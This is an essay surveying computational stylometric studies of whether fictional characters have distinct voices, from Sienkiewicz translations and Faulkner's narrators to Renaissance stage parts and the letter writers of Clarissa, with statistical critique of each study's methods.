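If a character's profile depends on particular words, translation should destroy it, because the translator replaces every word. Jan Rybicki's *Burrowing into Translation*, first presented at a conference in 2004 and published as a journal article in 2006, tested this on three historical novels by the Polish writer Henryk Sienkiewicz, *With Fire and Sword*, *The Deluge* and *Pan Michael*, published in the 1880s. The study compared the originals with Jeremiah Curtin's almost word-for-word translation of 1890–93 and W. S. Kuniczak's much freer one of 1991.

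For each version separately, he took the thirty most common words in the dialogue and correlated the characters' profiles, as Burrows had. He then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges the characters on a flat map so that the distances between them match the correlations as closely as possible. The English and Polish word lists can't correspond, if only because Polish has no "the" or "a", but translation could still preserve the arrangement of the characters.

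Some of the differences and similarities between voices survived translation. Zagłoba, a boastful old nobleman often compared to Falstaff, and the soldier Wołodyjowski talk almost identically in the Polish text of *The Deluge*, and they stayed very close in both translations. The women were at the edge of almost every map. Polish past-tense verbs mark the speaker's sex, but English ones don't, so grammar alone can't explain why the women stayed at the edge in English. Short parts might explain it, since a profile based on few words is more erratic.

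The translations preserved differences of nationality less well. In the Polish version of *With Fire and Sword*, the speech of characters on the two sides of the Polish-Ukrainian conflict differed visibly. The contrast was faint in Kuniczak's translation and almost absent in Curtin's. The heroine Helena's Ukrainian background was plain in the original but disappeared from both translations.

Curtin translated literally, but his translation did not preserve the characters' voices. Zagłoba's voice was most consistent from novel to novel in the Polish and least consistent in Curtin's version. Curtin also made the Polish gentry sound less alike than Sienkiewicz had, so a translator can introduce differences between characters that the author never wrote. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring intentions from a map of any author's characters, including Austen's.

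Rybicki also plotted the two translations together. By the third novel, the characters shifted in almost the same direction from Curtin's version to Kuniczak's. A translator's habits, or a century of change in English, had moved the whole cast but kept much of the characters' arrangement relative to one another.

### Faulkner's narrators

In *Can Authors Alter Their Wordprints?*, Hiatt and Hilton (1990) examined whether one novelist could produce several "wordprints", supposed fingerprints made of common-word habits. The question mattered because Hilton had used wordprints to argue that several people wrote the Book of Mormon. William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* was a natural test because fifteen characters take turns narrating it.

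Only three of them, Darl, Tull and Vardaman, say enough for the method to be used. The blog post *The Voices in Faulkner's Head* (2014) explains that the method compares two texts on many patterns of common words and counts the "rejections", the patterns on which they differ significantly. Two samples by the same author usually produced two or three rejections. Hilton had concluded from earlier tests that seven or more meant different authors.

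Tull and Vardaman differed so much from Faulkner's other samples that they looked like the work of separate authors. For example, 16.3% of Vardaman's uses of "the" followed "in", compared with between 5.7% and 7.5% for the others. Vardaman is a small boy who keeps saying where things are, such as his dead mother "in the box". By contrast, two narrators in a novel by Robert Heinlein were nearly indistinguishable, as were Mark Twain's Adam and Eve.

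The test therefore showed that Faulkner could write distinguishable voices. The result also contradicts the test's own rule, since seven rejections can evidently occur within one author's work. *The Voices in Faulkner's Head* reports that most of his other patterns stayed the same from text to text, so he seems to have changed a few habits a great deal.

### Is Dickens a hundred times as varied as Austen?

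Hiatt later extended the work to James Joyce, but Faulkner remained the only success. Fields, Bassist and Roper (2017) thought the earlier analyses too simple. Their paper, *Characters in 19th Century Novels Display Distinctive Voices*, applied PCA to eight novels: Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and *Sense and Sensibility*, Charles Dickens's *Oliver Twist* and *Great Expectations*, James Fenimore Cooper's *The Last of the Mohicans* and *The Deerslayer*, and Twain's *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn*.

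They kept characters with more than 500 quoted words, whereas Burrows required 2,000. This left 30 characters by Austen, 37 by Dickens, 22 by Cooper and 23 by Twain. They cut the characters' speech into blocks of 200 words and the narrators' text into blocks of 2,000, then counted words that depend little on context.

In every novel, the narrator's voice was distinct from the characters' voices. To compare the novelists, Fields and colleagues left out the narrators, plotted one dot per character and drew an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in several dimensions, around each novelist's characters. They took its volume as a measure of how diverse the voices were. Dickens's ellipsoid was the largest, followed by Twain's, Austen's and Cooper's. With fifteen principal components, Dickens's had about a hundred times the volume of Austen's.

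The unequal blocks distort the comparison with narrators. Suppose a word makes up 3% of everybody's language. Chance alone gives its frequency a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points in the characters' 200-word blocks, but only 0.38 in the narrator's 2,000-word blocks. The characters' dots would therefore scatter about 3.2 times as widely (the square root of 10) even if each character were exactly as consistent as the narrator. Block size doesn't move the centre of each group of dots, so the gap between narrator and characters is probably real, but narration and conversation differ in pronouns and tenses whoever writes them.

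Differences in the size of characters' parts might explain some of Dickens's lead over Austen. The 2,000-word blocks can't, because the ellipsoids exclude narrators. A character's average over 500 words has twice the chance variation of an average over 2,000, so an author with many small parts will seem more diverse. Šeļa and colleagues found that characters with smaller parts in plays tend to measure as more distinctive. Spelling could also make characters seem more different. Twain writes Jim's "the" as "de", and unless the researchers modernised it, Jim would seem to hardly use the most common word in English.

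The figure of one hundred is also much less dramatic than it sounds. Volume multiplies the widths in all fifteen dimensions, so the average ratio per dimension is the fifteenth root:

100^(1/15) ≈ 1.36

Dickens's cast is about 36% more spread out than Austen's in a typical direction. The same 36% would make the ratio of the ellipsoids' volumes 1.8 with two components and about 12 with eight, so adding components makes the gap look larger even if the authors differ no more in the new directions than in the old ones. The estimates of the ellipsoids are also imprecise. Fitting one in fifteen dimensions requires estimating 120 variances and covariances, and Austen's is based on only 30 characters.

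The team's later work on the Book of Mormon corrected for dimension, according to *Voice Diversity* (2021), an article from Scripture Central, a nonprofit that argues for the book's ancient authorship. The team divided each volume by the number of characters and took the nth root, where n is the number of components. Applying that formula to Dickens and Austen reduces the ratio to about 1.34. The article also reports that the novelists' characters still generally cluster by author, with Tom Sawyer closer to Twain's other characters than to Austen's, which agrees with Burrows's family groups.

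Even a fair measure of spread would not show that each character has a consistent voice. If a novelist gave every character a random mixture of styles, some would end up far from the others by chance, and a second sample of their speech would put them somewhere else. Fields and colleagues ran a multivariate analysis of variance, which compares differences between characters with variation among each character's own blocks. Scripture Central reports that differences so large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. This result is better evidence of character voice than the volumes, but a few very unusual speakers would be enough to produce it, even if everyone else talked alike. Shuffling the 200-word blocks among an author's characters and recalculating the volume would show how much of the spread comes from chance. To find out whether a particular Dickens character has a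 stable voice, the researchers would have to test whether some of that character's blocks could identify the rest.

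## 666 characters from the English Renaissance stage

English drama offers far more speakers than Jane Austen's novels do. For *Style, Computers, and Early Modern Drama* (2017), Hugh Craig and Brett Greatley-Hirsch gathered 243 plays that professional companies performed between 1580 and 1642, and took all 666 characters with at least 2,000 words of dialogue. Treating each part as a separate text has some historical basis, because actors of the period learned their roles from a paper roll containing only their own lines and cues.

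Two parts might resemble each other because one playwright wrote both, because they belong to the same character in a play and its sequel, or because they are the same type of role. A jealous husband by one playwright, for example, may talk much like a jealous husband by another. John Marston's *Antonio and Mellida* opens with boy actors discussing their parts as types, among them a proud duke, a braggart and a parasite.

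### Measuring 221,445 pairs

Craig and Greatley-Hirsch counted the 100 most common function words and turned each count into a percentage of the part. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the percentages of word i in the parts of characters A and B, the squared Euclidean distance between them is:

D(A, B) = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₀₀ − b₁₀₀)²

Comparing every part with every other gives 666 × 665 / 2 = 221,445 distances. About half are below 15, and the largest are above 82.5.

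This measure squares the differences in word frequency, which gives large differences extra weight, and unlike Burrows's Delta, it doesn't divide by each word's standard deviation. A difference of two percentage points in "I" adds 4 to the distance, while a difference of 0.2 points in "now" adds 0.04. The result depends mostly on a few very frequent words, such as "the", "and", "I" and "you". Since pronouns depend on who is talking to whom, a character's role probably affects this measure more than it affects Delta.

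Chance also contributes to every distance. The 100 words make up almost half of the dialogue. If a perfectly consistent speaker produced two samples of nA and nB words, choosing each word independently at fixed rates, the expected distance between the samples would be roughly:

4,800 × (1/nA + 1/nB)

That is 4.8 for two samples of 2,000 words and 1.2 for two samples of 8,000. Two halves of an actual part would probably differ by more, because real speakers talk about different things to different people. A distance below 5 is therefore very small, and long parts reach it more easily.

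### The ten closest pairs

These are the ten closest pairs, starting with the closest:

| Characters | Plays | Playwrights |
|---|---|---|
| Tamburlaine and Tamburlaine | *Tamburlaine the Great*, Parts 1 and 2 | Christopher Marlowe |
| Richard III and Hoffman | *Richard III*; *Hoffman* | William Shakespeare; Henry Chettle |
| Ithocles and Orgilus | *The Broken Heart* | John Ford |
| Herod and Antipater | *Herod and Antipater* | Gervase Markham and William Sampson |
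| Bosola and Flamineo | *The Duchess of Malfi*; *The White Devil* | John Webster |
| Richard III and Volpone | *Richard III*; *Volpone* | William Shakespeare; Ben Jonson |
| Sejanus and Cicero | *Sejanus*; *Catiline* | Ben Jonson |
| Witgood and Quomodo | *A Trick to Catch the Old One*; *Michaelmas Term* | Thomas Middleton |
| Faustus and Barabas | *Doctor Faustus*; *The Jew of Malta* | Christopher Marlowe |
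| Byron and Byron | *Byron's Conspiracy*; *Byron's Tragedy* | George Chapman |

Eight of the ten pairs share an author, far more than chance would produce, and both exceptions involve Richard III. Šeļa and colleagues had 127 Shakespeare parts of at least 2,000 words in their own collection. That many parts would form 8,001 pairs, less than 4% of the 221,445 possible pairs here, and most other playwrights would contribute far fewer.

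Ten pairs are still a tiny selection from the extreme end of the range, where long parts have an advantage. Richard III, Cicero, Barabas and the Byron of *Byron's Tragedy* all appear in the table and are among the only eleven characters with more than 8,000 words. A fuller test of authorial style would count how many of the 666 parts have their nearest match in a part by the same author.

Characters by the same author also tend to have similar roles and appear in the same genre. Bosola and Flamineo are both brooding, philosophical villains in tragedies by Webster, and Witgood and Quomodo are schemers in Middleton's comedies of London life. From these pairs alone, we can't tell how much of the likeness comes from the playwright and how much from the role.

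Ithocles and Orgilus are a more surprising pair because they are enemies in the same play. Ithocles has prevented his sister from marrying Orgilus, who eventually murders him. Yet for sixteen of the twenty most common words, both men fall on the same side of the overall average, and their rates for "and", "of", "you", "in" and "have" are especially close. Ford evidently didn't give them contrasting styles to match their conflict, at least in the words counted here.

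### Characters who return in sequels

A character who reappears in a sequel usually has the same author, a similar story and some of the same companions, so the two versions of the character ought to match closely. Craig and Greatley-Hirsch had sixteen such pairings. The two Tamburlaines were the closest of all 221,445 pairs, and the two Byrons were the tenth closest. But eight of the sixteen had distances over 7.5, which the book describes as only a little closer than a random pair.

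The two Falstaffs of *Henry IV* were the seventh closest of the sixteen pairings, and were further apart than Ithocles and his murderer. The Falstaff of *The Merry Wives of Windsor* was more than 7.5 from each of them, further than they were from each other. Prince Hal in Part 1 of *Henry IV* was closer to the king he becomes in *Henry V* than to Hal in Part 2. A character's common words change with his situation, and the two most distant pairings compare Henry IV as king with the same man in *Richard II*, where he spends much of the play as a rebel.

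Still, the sequels are more consistent than the book's description suggests. Eight of the sixteen sequel pairings have a distance of 7.5 or less. Only about 4% of all pairs are that close, so we would expect fewer than one among sixteen random pairs. Some of the remaining distance must also come from chance, particularly in the shorter parts.

Even so, this doesn't establish that the characters stay consistent, because their plays have much else in common. A better comparison would use different characters from the same two plays. If Falstaff in Part 1 were closer to Falstaff in Part 2 than to the other large roles in Part 2, neither the author nor the genre could explain the difference.

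### Richard III and the pull of the average

Richard III and Hoffman are close for a different reason from Ithocles and Orgilus. If M is the average profile of all 666 characters, we can rewrite the distance between A and B as:

D(A, B) = D(A, M) + D(B, M) − 2C

Here C is the sum, over the 100 words, of A's deviation from the average times B's. It is large when both characters overuse and underuse the same words. Ithocles and Orgilus are both some way from the average, but they are close to each other because their C is large. Richard and Hoffman are close to each other because both are near the average, not because they share any peculiarity.

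Richard is closer to the average than anyone else in the collection. Craig and Greatley-Hirsch also report that he has the lowest average distance from the other characters. With squared distances, these are much the same finding, because C averages to zero across the collection, so the character nearest the average is also nearest to the others on average.

Part of the explanation is that Richard speaks 8,368 words. By the same rough calculation as before, chance alone would put a 2,000-word part about 2.4 from its speaker's true profile, but a part as long as Richard's only about 0.6. A long part also has room for more kinds of talk. Richard gives orders, confers with allies, woos two women, insults enemies and confides in the audience. The habits of one situation offset those of another, which can't happen in a part that is mostly quarrelling.

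Šeļa and colleagues, who compare characters only with others in the same play, make a similar point about the gravedigger in *Hamlet*. He talks about gallows and graves, but we never learn how he would speak if he had to rule a country. His vocabulary looks special partly because he talks about so little else in the play.

Length explains only part of this, though. Richard is unusually close to his nearest matches even compared with the other ten characters who speak more than 8,000 words, including Hamlet and Iago. Craig and Greatley-Hirsch attribute this to his part being exceptionally balanced. After Hoffman, his nearest matches include Volpone, Faustus, Barabas, Sir Thomas More and Pericles.

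These characters share with Richard a large and varied part in the main action. Several are schemers, but villainy doesn't explain the similarity, since Pericles is a hero of romance and Arden of Faversham, another close match, is a murdered husband. Seven of the ten characters furthest from Richard are what critics call humours characters, comic figures with one marked obsession. One of the seven is Fluellen, the Welsh captain in *Henry V*, whose part is the most unusual of all 666.

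### The plays of 1599

*Sisters under the Skin* (2017), the book chapter that presents these results, compares characters from plays close in date, using eleven surviving plays from 1599. Among their 35 parts of at least 2,000 words, the closest pair is Brutus and Cassius in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, at a distance of 3.18.

Fewer than 0.3% of pairs in the full collection are less than 5 apart. By the rough formula for chance, two samples of about 3,000 words from one consistent speaker would also be about 3.2 apart. Both men use "I", "my" and "a" less than most characters do. After they kill Caesar, they speak for the conspirators as a group, saying "we" and "us" and completing each other's thoughts.

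Craig and Greatley-Hirsch think it would be hard to assign these speeches correctly to Brutus and Cassius if the names were missing, though Pope believed any reader of Shakespeare could do so. The two men's outlooks are easier to tell apart, since Brutus is more philosophical and Cassius more pragmatic, and they later quarrel.

In a cluster analysis of the 35 parts, the three large parts in *Julius Caesar* (Brutus, Cassius and Mark Antony) were more like each other than like any other part. No other play's large parts grouped together in this way. The seven in Jonson's *Every Man Out of His Humour* were spread across four groups, and one of them, Macilente, joined the *Julius Caesar* characters and two kings from English history plays. King Edward IV was grouped with more domestic characters in the first part of Thomas Heywood's *Edward IV* and with rulers and statesmen in the second.

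The groups did not follow author or genre. Some contained characters from tragedies, comedies and histories by up to four playwrights. *Sisters under the Skin* describes a broad division between serious, all-round protagonists, who joined groups early in the process, and eccentrics, who joined late, with Fluellen last.

This is stronger evidence that role matters than that authorship doesn't. Only Shakespeare, Thomas Dekker and Heywood are each known to have written two of the eleven plays, so for most playwrights the sample can't show whether characters from different plays by the same author talk alike. It does show that characters in the same play, who share an author and a story, often don't talk alike. *Julius Caesar* may be an exception because its leading men spend so much of the play discussing the same public business.

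### Speech-makers and busybodies

Each distance combines all hundred percentages into one number. To find which words vary together, Craig and Greatley-Hirsch applied principal components analysis to 531 of the parts, from 197 plays performed between 1580 and 1619.

The strongest component contrasts prepositions with auxiliary verbs. Stately kings and commentators are at the prepositional end, and King David from George Peele's *David and Bethsabe* is the extreme case. Even when he greets the woman he loves, he makes an elaborate comparison with the sun passing through the zodiac. The title character of John Fletcher's *The Humorous Lieutenant*, a brave soldier and a hypochondriac, is at the other end. He talks in short bursts about how he feels and what he should do next.

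The second component contrasts "I", "me", "my", "thou", "thee" and "thy" with "a", "and", "the" and some prepositions. Lovers and quarrelling characters use more of the pronouns, while characters who analyse political, legal or military affairs use more of the articles and prepositions. Whatever his personality, an analyst addressing his peers has little reason to say "thou", because it is the form for intimates and inferiors.

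Some characters by different playwrights are close together on these two components. Beatrice in Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing* is near Florimell, another outspoken young woman, in John Day's *Humour Out of Breath*. Marlowe's Dido is near Romeo, and both talk mainly about their own feelings and the person they love. Falstaff in the first part of *Henry IV* is near Lorenzo, an amorous old man in Chapman's *May Day*, although Chapman may have modelled Lorenzo on Falstaff.

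The chapter takes its title from the likeness between Queen Margaret in *Henry VI, Part 3* and the Duke of Anjou in Marlowe's *The Massacre at Paris*. Both are embattled politicians who curse their enemies and make formal public speeches, and both use "and" unusually often, with z-scores of 1.74 and 1.70. Craig and Greatley-Hirsch call them sisters under the skin, characters by different playwrights who share an orientation to their dramatic worlds.

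Authorship could explain this match too. The book lists *Henry VI, Part 3* as the work of Shakespeare and others, and the New Oxford Shakespeare of 2016 names Marlowe as one of the collaborators. Date and genre could also explain it, since both plays are histories from the early 1590s. The language of plays changed in the generation between Peele's David and Fletcher's lieutenant, so date may account for some of their contrast as well.

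The matches between roles are suggestive, but 531 parts form 140,715 pairs, and the map's two components leave out much of the variation. A reader who knows the plots will always find a few neighbours on the map with similar stories. Stronger evidence would be that neighbours share a role more often than other pairs do.

### How author and role can both matter

In *Authors and Characters* (2012), Burrows and Craig examined how the speaking parts in a set of seventeenth-century plays group by character and by playwright. They found measurable differences between characters' speech, but the differences between authors outweighed them. Šeļa and colleagues quote their conclusion: "The diversity of styles within an author always remains within bounds."

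This is consistent with Richard III's being closer to Hoffman than to any other Shakespeare character, because the bounds of two authors can overlap. Shakespeare's characters may occupy one region of the map and Chettle's another, and a character in the overlap can be closest to one of the other author's characters without being unusual for his own author.

An authorial style can be strong even when two authors' characters overlap heavily, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one playwright's characters use "and" at an average rate of 3.3% and another's at 3.0%, and the standard deviation within each cast is 0.5 percentage points. If we pick one character from each cast, the character from the first cast will have the higher rate only about two times in three. The expected squared difference between two characters is 0.50 if they share an author and 0.59 if they don't, so the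 author has little effect on how much any particular pair differs in their use of this word.

If we average 50 characters by each playwright, however, the difference of 0.3 points is three times its standard error, and the playwrights are fairly easy to tell apart. A character's role can greatly change how often a word appears in one part, while the author's habits shift its frequency slightly in the same direction across all the parts. Combining many words with small differences like this can also identify the author of a single part, if it is long enough.

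This may be why authorship seems to matter more in whole plays than in single parts. Craig reports that authorship affects the resemblances between texts much more than genre or period does. A play mixes masters, servants, lovers and fools, so many of the differences between roles cancel out, but the playwright's habits remain. A long part does some of this averaging by itself, so it should lose some of the marks of its role while keeping those of its author. Richard III's nearest matches show, though, that an author's habits can also be close to the average.

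The results also depend on which words are counted. Craig picked his 40 words to separate Shakespeare from Fletcher, so they will bring out more authorial style. Many of the 100 most common function words vary more with the situation than with the author, so that list will bring out more effects of role, even in the same plays.

Craig's test on *Henry VIII* avoids much of this problem by comparing the two playwrights' lines for the same characters. In the corresponding test for role, readers would label the 666 parts as lovers, schemers, rulers and so on before anyone counted words. If schemers by different playwrights were closer to each other than to lovers of the same date and genre, a shared author could not explain the likeness. Researchers could also compare that effect with the distance between a playwright's own schemers and lovers.

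## Novels in letters and novels with several narrators

In an epistolary novel, the characters' letters tell the whole story, while other novels divide the story among several first-person narrators. In both, one author writes at length as several people, with no separate narrator. Every word of a letter belongs to its supposed writer, so researchers do not have to decide whether free indirect speech belongs to the narrator or a character. The characters also all write the same kind of text, often about the same events, which removes some of the differences that separate a king's speeches from a servant's answers.

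Novels in letters and novels with several narrators give authors plenty of room to create distinct voices, but some authors may not have wanted to. Dinu and Uban (2017), in *Finding a Character's Voice*, cite the literary theorists René Wellek and Austin Warren for the view that giving characters strongly individual voices is a rather modern practice. If so, an eighteenth-century novel whose letter writers sound alike doesn't necessarily show that its author lacked skill.

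### Collins, Foster, Burney and Woolf

In a 2008 conference paper, *The Moonstone and The Coquette*, Hoover treated narrators and letter writers as separate authors. In Wilkie Collins's *The Moonstone* (1868), several narrators tell the story of a stolen diamond. Hannah Webster Foster's *The Coquette* (1797) is an American novel in letters, based on a notorious true story. Hoover first checked, using 46 Victorian novels, that common words could distinguish Collins from five of his contemporaries, because a failure to separate his narrators would mean little if the same method couldn't separate real authors.

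Hoover then cut the narratives in *The Moonstone* into sections of 4,300 to 6,900 words. Cluster analysis consistently grouped each narrator's sections together for six of the seven narrators. Some analyses did so for all seven when he used a version of the method he had designed for variation within a single text. He concluded that the narrators behave very much as if they were different authors.

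One objection is that Hoover adjusted the analysis until each narrator's sections grouped together, in which case the grouping can't prove that the narrators have consistent styles. He replied that the groups stayed the same over a wide range of word-list lengths, whereas accidental groups would keep changing. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single setting, but the tests aren't independent, because the longer lists contain the shorter ones. Foster's novel is a better answer to the objection, because a range of settings didn't produce the right groups there.

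For *The Coquette*, Hoover tested 13 sections of about 3,000 words each, by six letter writers, using lists of 300 to 700 common words. Letters by the heroine, Eliza, and by her suitor Boyer appeared in both main branches of the tree. The letters from Eliza's friend Lucy were grouped with Eliza's last letters to Lucy as strongly as any correctly matched sections were with each other.

Hoover concludes that Foster failed to create distinct and consistent characters. Boyer might write differently to a male friend than to Eliza, and Eliza's last letters are full of despair because Boyer has rejected her, but neither explains why Boyer's letters to Eliza grouped with Eliza's own early letters to Lucy. Hoover adds that excuses like these can almost always be found after the fact.

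Only four letter writers in Fanny Burney's *Evelina* have enough text to analyse, but they were much more distinct and consistent than Foster's, even though Evelina writes to both her adoptive father and a friend, and grows up in the course of the novel. The 34 sections were only about 2,500 words long, so section length can't explain Foster's poor result.

Virginia Woolf's *The Waves* is a harder case. It consists almost entirely of monologues by six characters, and Burrows had found them closer to one another than Austen's characters are. The critic Stephen Ramsay argued that it is a category error to treat whether they share one voice as a problem to be solved. But he also counted 90 words that all three men use and none of the women do, and 14 that all three women use and none of the men do.

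Hoover (2016) pointed out in *Argument, Evidence, and the Limits of Digital Literary Studies* that the men have about 35,000 words and the women only 20,000, even without Bernard's long final chapter. The apparent gender gap came from this difference in the amount of text. When Hoover cut every monologue to a random 6,067 words, the length of the shortest, there were 29 men-only words and 31 women-only words.

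Rare words can also mislead when they cluster in one passage. In *Making Waves*, Hoover notes that "tick" and "hoot" each occur four times in the monologues, always in Bernard's. But all eight occurrences fall within three consecutive sentences, so the words are characteristic of that moment rather than of Bernard.

Four of the characters had enough text left over for Hoover to test whether their 6,067-word samples would pair with the rest of their own monologues. Only Bernard's and Louis's did when he used each character's most distinctive words by Ramsay's formula, but all four did in many of the analyses that used common words. Hoover concluded that the six voices are demonstrably different, though he agrees that they share a Woolf style. This is compatible with Burrows's finding, because Burrows measured how far apart the speakers are, and a small difference can identify a speaker if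 it is consistent enough.

### Plot, addressee and voice

In Hoover's tree for *The Moonstone*, sections that formed a pair were always adjacent in the narrative. Hoover took this as further evidence that the analysis was accurate. It also suggests that the use of common words varied with the events being narrated. Collins's narrators mostly narrate one after another, so sections by the same narrator tend to share a stretch of plot as well as a voice.

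In *Textual Variation, Text Randomization, and Microanalysis* (2016), Hoover found that the last sections of Bram Stoker's *Dracula* by Mina, Jonathan Harker and Dr Seward grouped with each other and with Van Helsing's only section, instead of with the same narrators' earlier sections. All of them narrate the race to catch Dracula. When Hoover cut these texts into shorter sections and based the word list on equal amounts of text from each narrator, most of the voices separated again. One of Mina's sections still grouped with Jonathan's, but it is mainly a memo and not part of her journal.

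To counter such effects, Hoover shuffled each narrator's text before cutting it into sections, so that each section contained a little of every scene. With shuffling, all nine main narrators of *The Moonstone* separated over a wide range of analysis settings. So did the narrators of *As I Lay Dying*, where the analysis without shuffling had grouped Tull's sections with Cash's. Shuffling only slightly improved the separation of the letter writers in *The Coquette*.

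But shuffling makes the test much easier to pass. Two shuffled sections by one narrator are random samples of the same text, so they differ only by chance. They will group together if that narrator's text differs on average from the others for any reason, including the events it describes. If we cut Seward's 35,000 words at the midpoint and shuffled each half separately, the test might well separate the halves as if they had different narrators. Hoover asks whether shuffling could create false groups, and running this control on several novels would show how often it does. *The Coquette* is the most informative of the shuffled results, because Foster's letter writers remained hard to separate even after shuffling.

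In letters, a character's voice may also change with the addressee. The blog post *Probabilistic Detection of Character Voices in Fiction* (2017) describes a program that grouped 180 long letters from Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* without author labels. The program put most of Anna Howe's letters together, but it split those of her friend Clarissa into two groups, one closer to Anna's letters and the other closer to those of Lovelace, the man who pursues Clarissa. The post suggests that Clarissa may have written the first group to Anna and the second to the men, but this is a guess, because nobody compared the groups with the addressees.

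One way to separate a voice from its plot is to look for the same narrator in another book. *Charles Brockden Brown* (Stewart, 2002) does this with two works by that early American novelist. Clara Wieland narrates most of *Wieland* (1798), but the villain Carwin, a ventriloquist, narrates chapter 23. He also narrates all of the unfinished *Carwin, the Biloquist*. Stewart applied PCA to fifty common words, punctuation, and the lengths of sentences and paragraphs. Chapter 23 grouped with the chapters of *Carwin*.

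But so did two chapters that Carwin doesn't narrate, Clara's final chapter and one by Pleyel, the man she loves. Stewart explains that critics had noticed a change in Clara's voice at the end, and that one critic regards Carwin as Pleyel's alter ego. Both readings may be right, but they are the kind of explanation that Hoover warned about. If three of the novel's 27 chapters had landed there at random, Carwin's would have been among them one time in nine.

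### Characters grouped within their author

Hoover's most important test of how character voice relates to authorial style compared Foster with five other late eighteenth-century epistolary novelists. He combined the letters from each writer to each addressee and cut them into 42 sections of about 3,500 words, by 22 letter writers. Many Delta analyses were completely correct. Cluster analysis was slightly less accurate, but several of its trees were correct for five of the six authors.

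Within each novel's branch, sections by the same letter writer strongly tended to sit together. The letters therefore grouped first by author, then by character. Collins's narrators could fit the same pattern. A tree made only from *The Moonstone* shows that its narrators differ consistently, but it includes no other author's work for judging how large those differences are.

Hoover's six-novel test used only one novel per author. A novel's letters share a plot, a setting and a cast as well as an author, so any of these could have made them cluster together. Elisabeth Wolff and Agatha Deken, two Dutch friends who wrote three epistolary novels together in the late eighteenth century, provide a better comparison. van Dalen-Oskam's 2013 conference paper, *Epistolary voices*, compared their novels with three by other Dutch authors. In samples of 25,000 words, the three joint novels separated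 clearly from the rest. The results were similar when she used only the 30 main characters, each with more than 17,000 words. Wolff and Deken's shared style evidently persisted across three different stories.

This nesting is tidier than the arrangement of the 666 stage parts, where the part closest to Richard III was by another playwright. The difference may come partly from the studies' designs, since hundreds of parts by many playwrights have far more chances to overlap than long samples from six authors.

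The characters in Wolff and Deken's first novel, *Sara Burgerhart* (1782), are less clearly distinguishable. The novel has 26 supposed writers, counting the authors themselves, and 15 of them wrote more than 2,000 words. To compare them, van Dalen-Oskam used a bootstrap consensus tree, which combines many cluster analyses with different word lists and keeps the groupings that recur. The writers were distinguishable when she treated each one's complete letters as a single text. When she cut the letters into samples of 2,000 words, many samples joined no group, and only Abraham Blankaart's formed a significant branch.

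The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tree has one text per writer and can show only that the writers differ, while the samples also test whether each writer is consistent. Only Blankaart's samples passed that test. The others may have failed partly because they were short, but Burney's sections were only about 500 words longer.

The private letters of Wolff and Deken suggest another reason for caution. Contemporaries assumed that the lively Wolff wrote the funny letters in the novels and the timid Deken the dull ones, though both women denied it. Van Dalen-Oskam compared 25,790 words of Wolff's private letters with 4,594 words of Deken's, all from the years around the first novel, and the tree showed no clear division between them. Either the two friends, who shared a house, had come to write very much alike, or the method wasn't sensitive enough for texts of this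 size. If it wasn't, it could also have missed real differences between Sara Burgerhart and her correspondents.

Van Dalen-Oskam notes that readers of the novel still recognise the letter writers, though perhaps by what they write about. In the journal version of the study, van Dalen-Oskam (2014) tried two tools for finding exactly which differences set the characters apart, but she judged both too subjective and planned to look beyond word frequencies.

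### How many styles are there in *Clarissa*?

Richardson wanted distinct voices, and says in his postscript to *Clarissa* (1748) that he meant the characters to be "various", "natural" and "well distinguished". The novel contains 789 letters and other documents, 918,624 words in all, by 35 fictional writers. Clarissa, Lovelace and their confidants, Anna Howe and John Belford, wrote 78% of them. Pearl, Lu and Haghighi (2017), in *The Character in the Letter*, tested whether a program could recognise these four.

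They measured 122 features of each letter, among them punctuation, word length, parts of speech, types of phrase, and terms of endearment. They then replaced each measurement with a score for how typical it was of a particular writer. If v is the value of a feature in a letter, the score is:

log( p(v | this writer) / p(v | all writers) )

To estimate the two probabilities, they took logarithms of the feature's values and fitted one bell curve to the writer's letters and another to all the letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logged frequency of dashes has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the novel, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in Anna's letters. Using natural logarithms, a letter with a value of 1 scores +1.2 for Anna, and a letter with a value of −1 scores −6.8 because that value would be very unusual for her. A habit of avoiding something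 can therefore also count for a lot.

A classifier called sparse multinomial logistic regression then learned a weight for each feature. For each writer, it multiplies the feature scores by their weights, adds up the results and turns the total sₖ into a probability:

P(writer k) = exp(sₖ) / ( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

"Sparse" means that the method penalises large weights in a way that sets many of them to exactly zero, so each writer ends up with a limited list of useful features. Pearl and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the letters, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every letter had been in a test. These were the results:

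| Writer | Letters | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | 193 | 0.565 | 0.551 | 0.558 | 0.24 |
| Clarissa | 244 | 0.515 | 0.557 | 0.535 | 0.31 |
| Belford | 104 | 0.389 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.13 |
| Anna | 78 | 0.205 | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.10 |

The last column, which is not in the study, gives the score for assigning letters to writers at random, in the right proportions. All four writers' scores are higher than that, so Richardson gave each of them some recognisable habits. But the program missed more than three quarters of Anna's letters, and attributing every letter to Clarissa would give Clarissa an F1 of 0.47, not far below her actual score. Relative to guessing, Belford is the most recognisable, although Pearl and colleagues class him as only somewhat distinctive.

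The same method had scored at least 0.89 with different real authors. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the documents in *Clarissa* average about 1,160 words, and some of the four writers' letters are only tens of words long. A better baseline would be letters of the same lengths by four real correspondents of the period.

Pearl and colleagues concluded that Richardson created two main styles, Lovelace's and Clarissa's, and derived Belford's from Lovelace's and Anna's from Clarissa's. They based this on the program's errors, since it confused both Belford and Anna with the two main characters but not with each other. That could happen simply because Lovelace and Clarissa wrote the most letters and so attract the most mistakes. The program's confusion of Clarissa with Anna, but not with Belford, is stronger evidence because Belford wrote more letters than Anna did.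 The blog post's program, which used a different method, also merged Lovelace's letters with Belford's.

If there were only two styles, counting each confidant's letters as the main character's should have raised the scores considerably. Lovelace's F1 rose from 0.558 to 0.586 and Clarissa's from 0.535 to 0.575. But the score from guessing also rises with the larger groups, from 0.24 to 0.38 for the men and from 0.31 to 0.41 for the women, so the merged groups did worse relative to chance than the separate characters. It is plausible that each main character's style resembles their confidant's, but saying there are only two styles oversimplifies.

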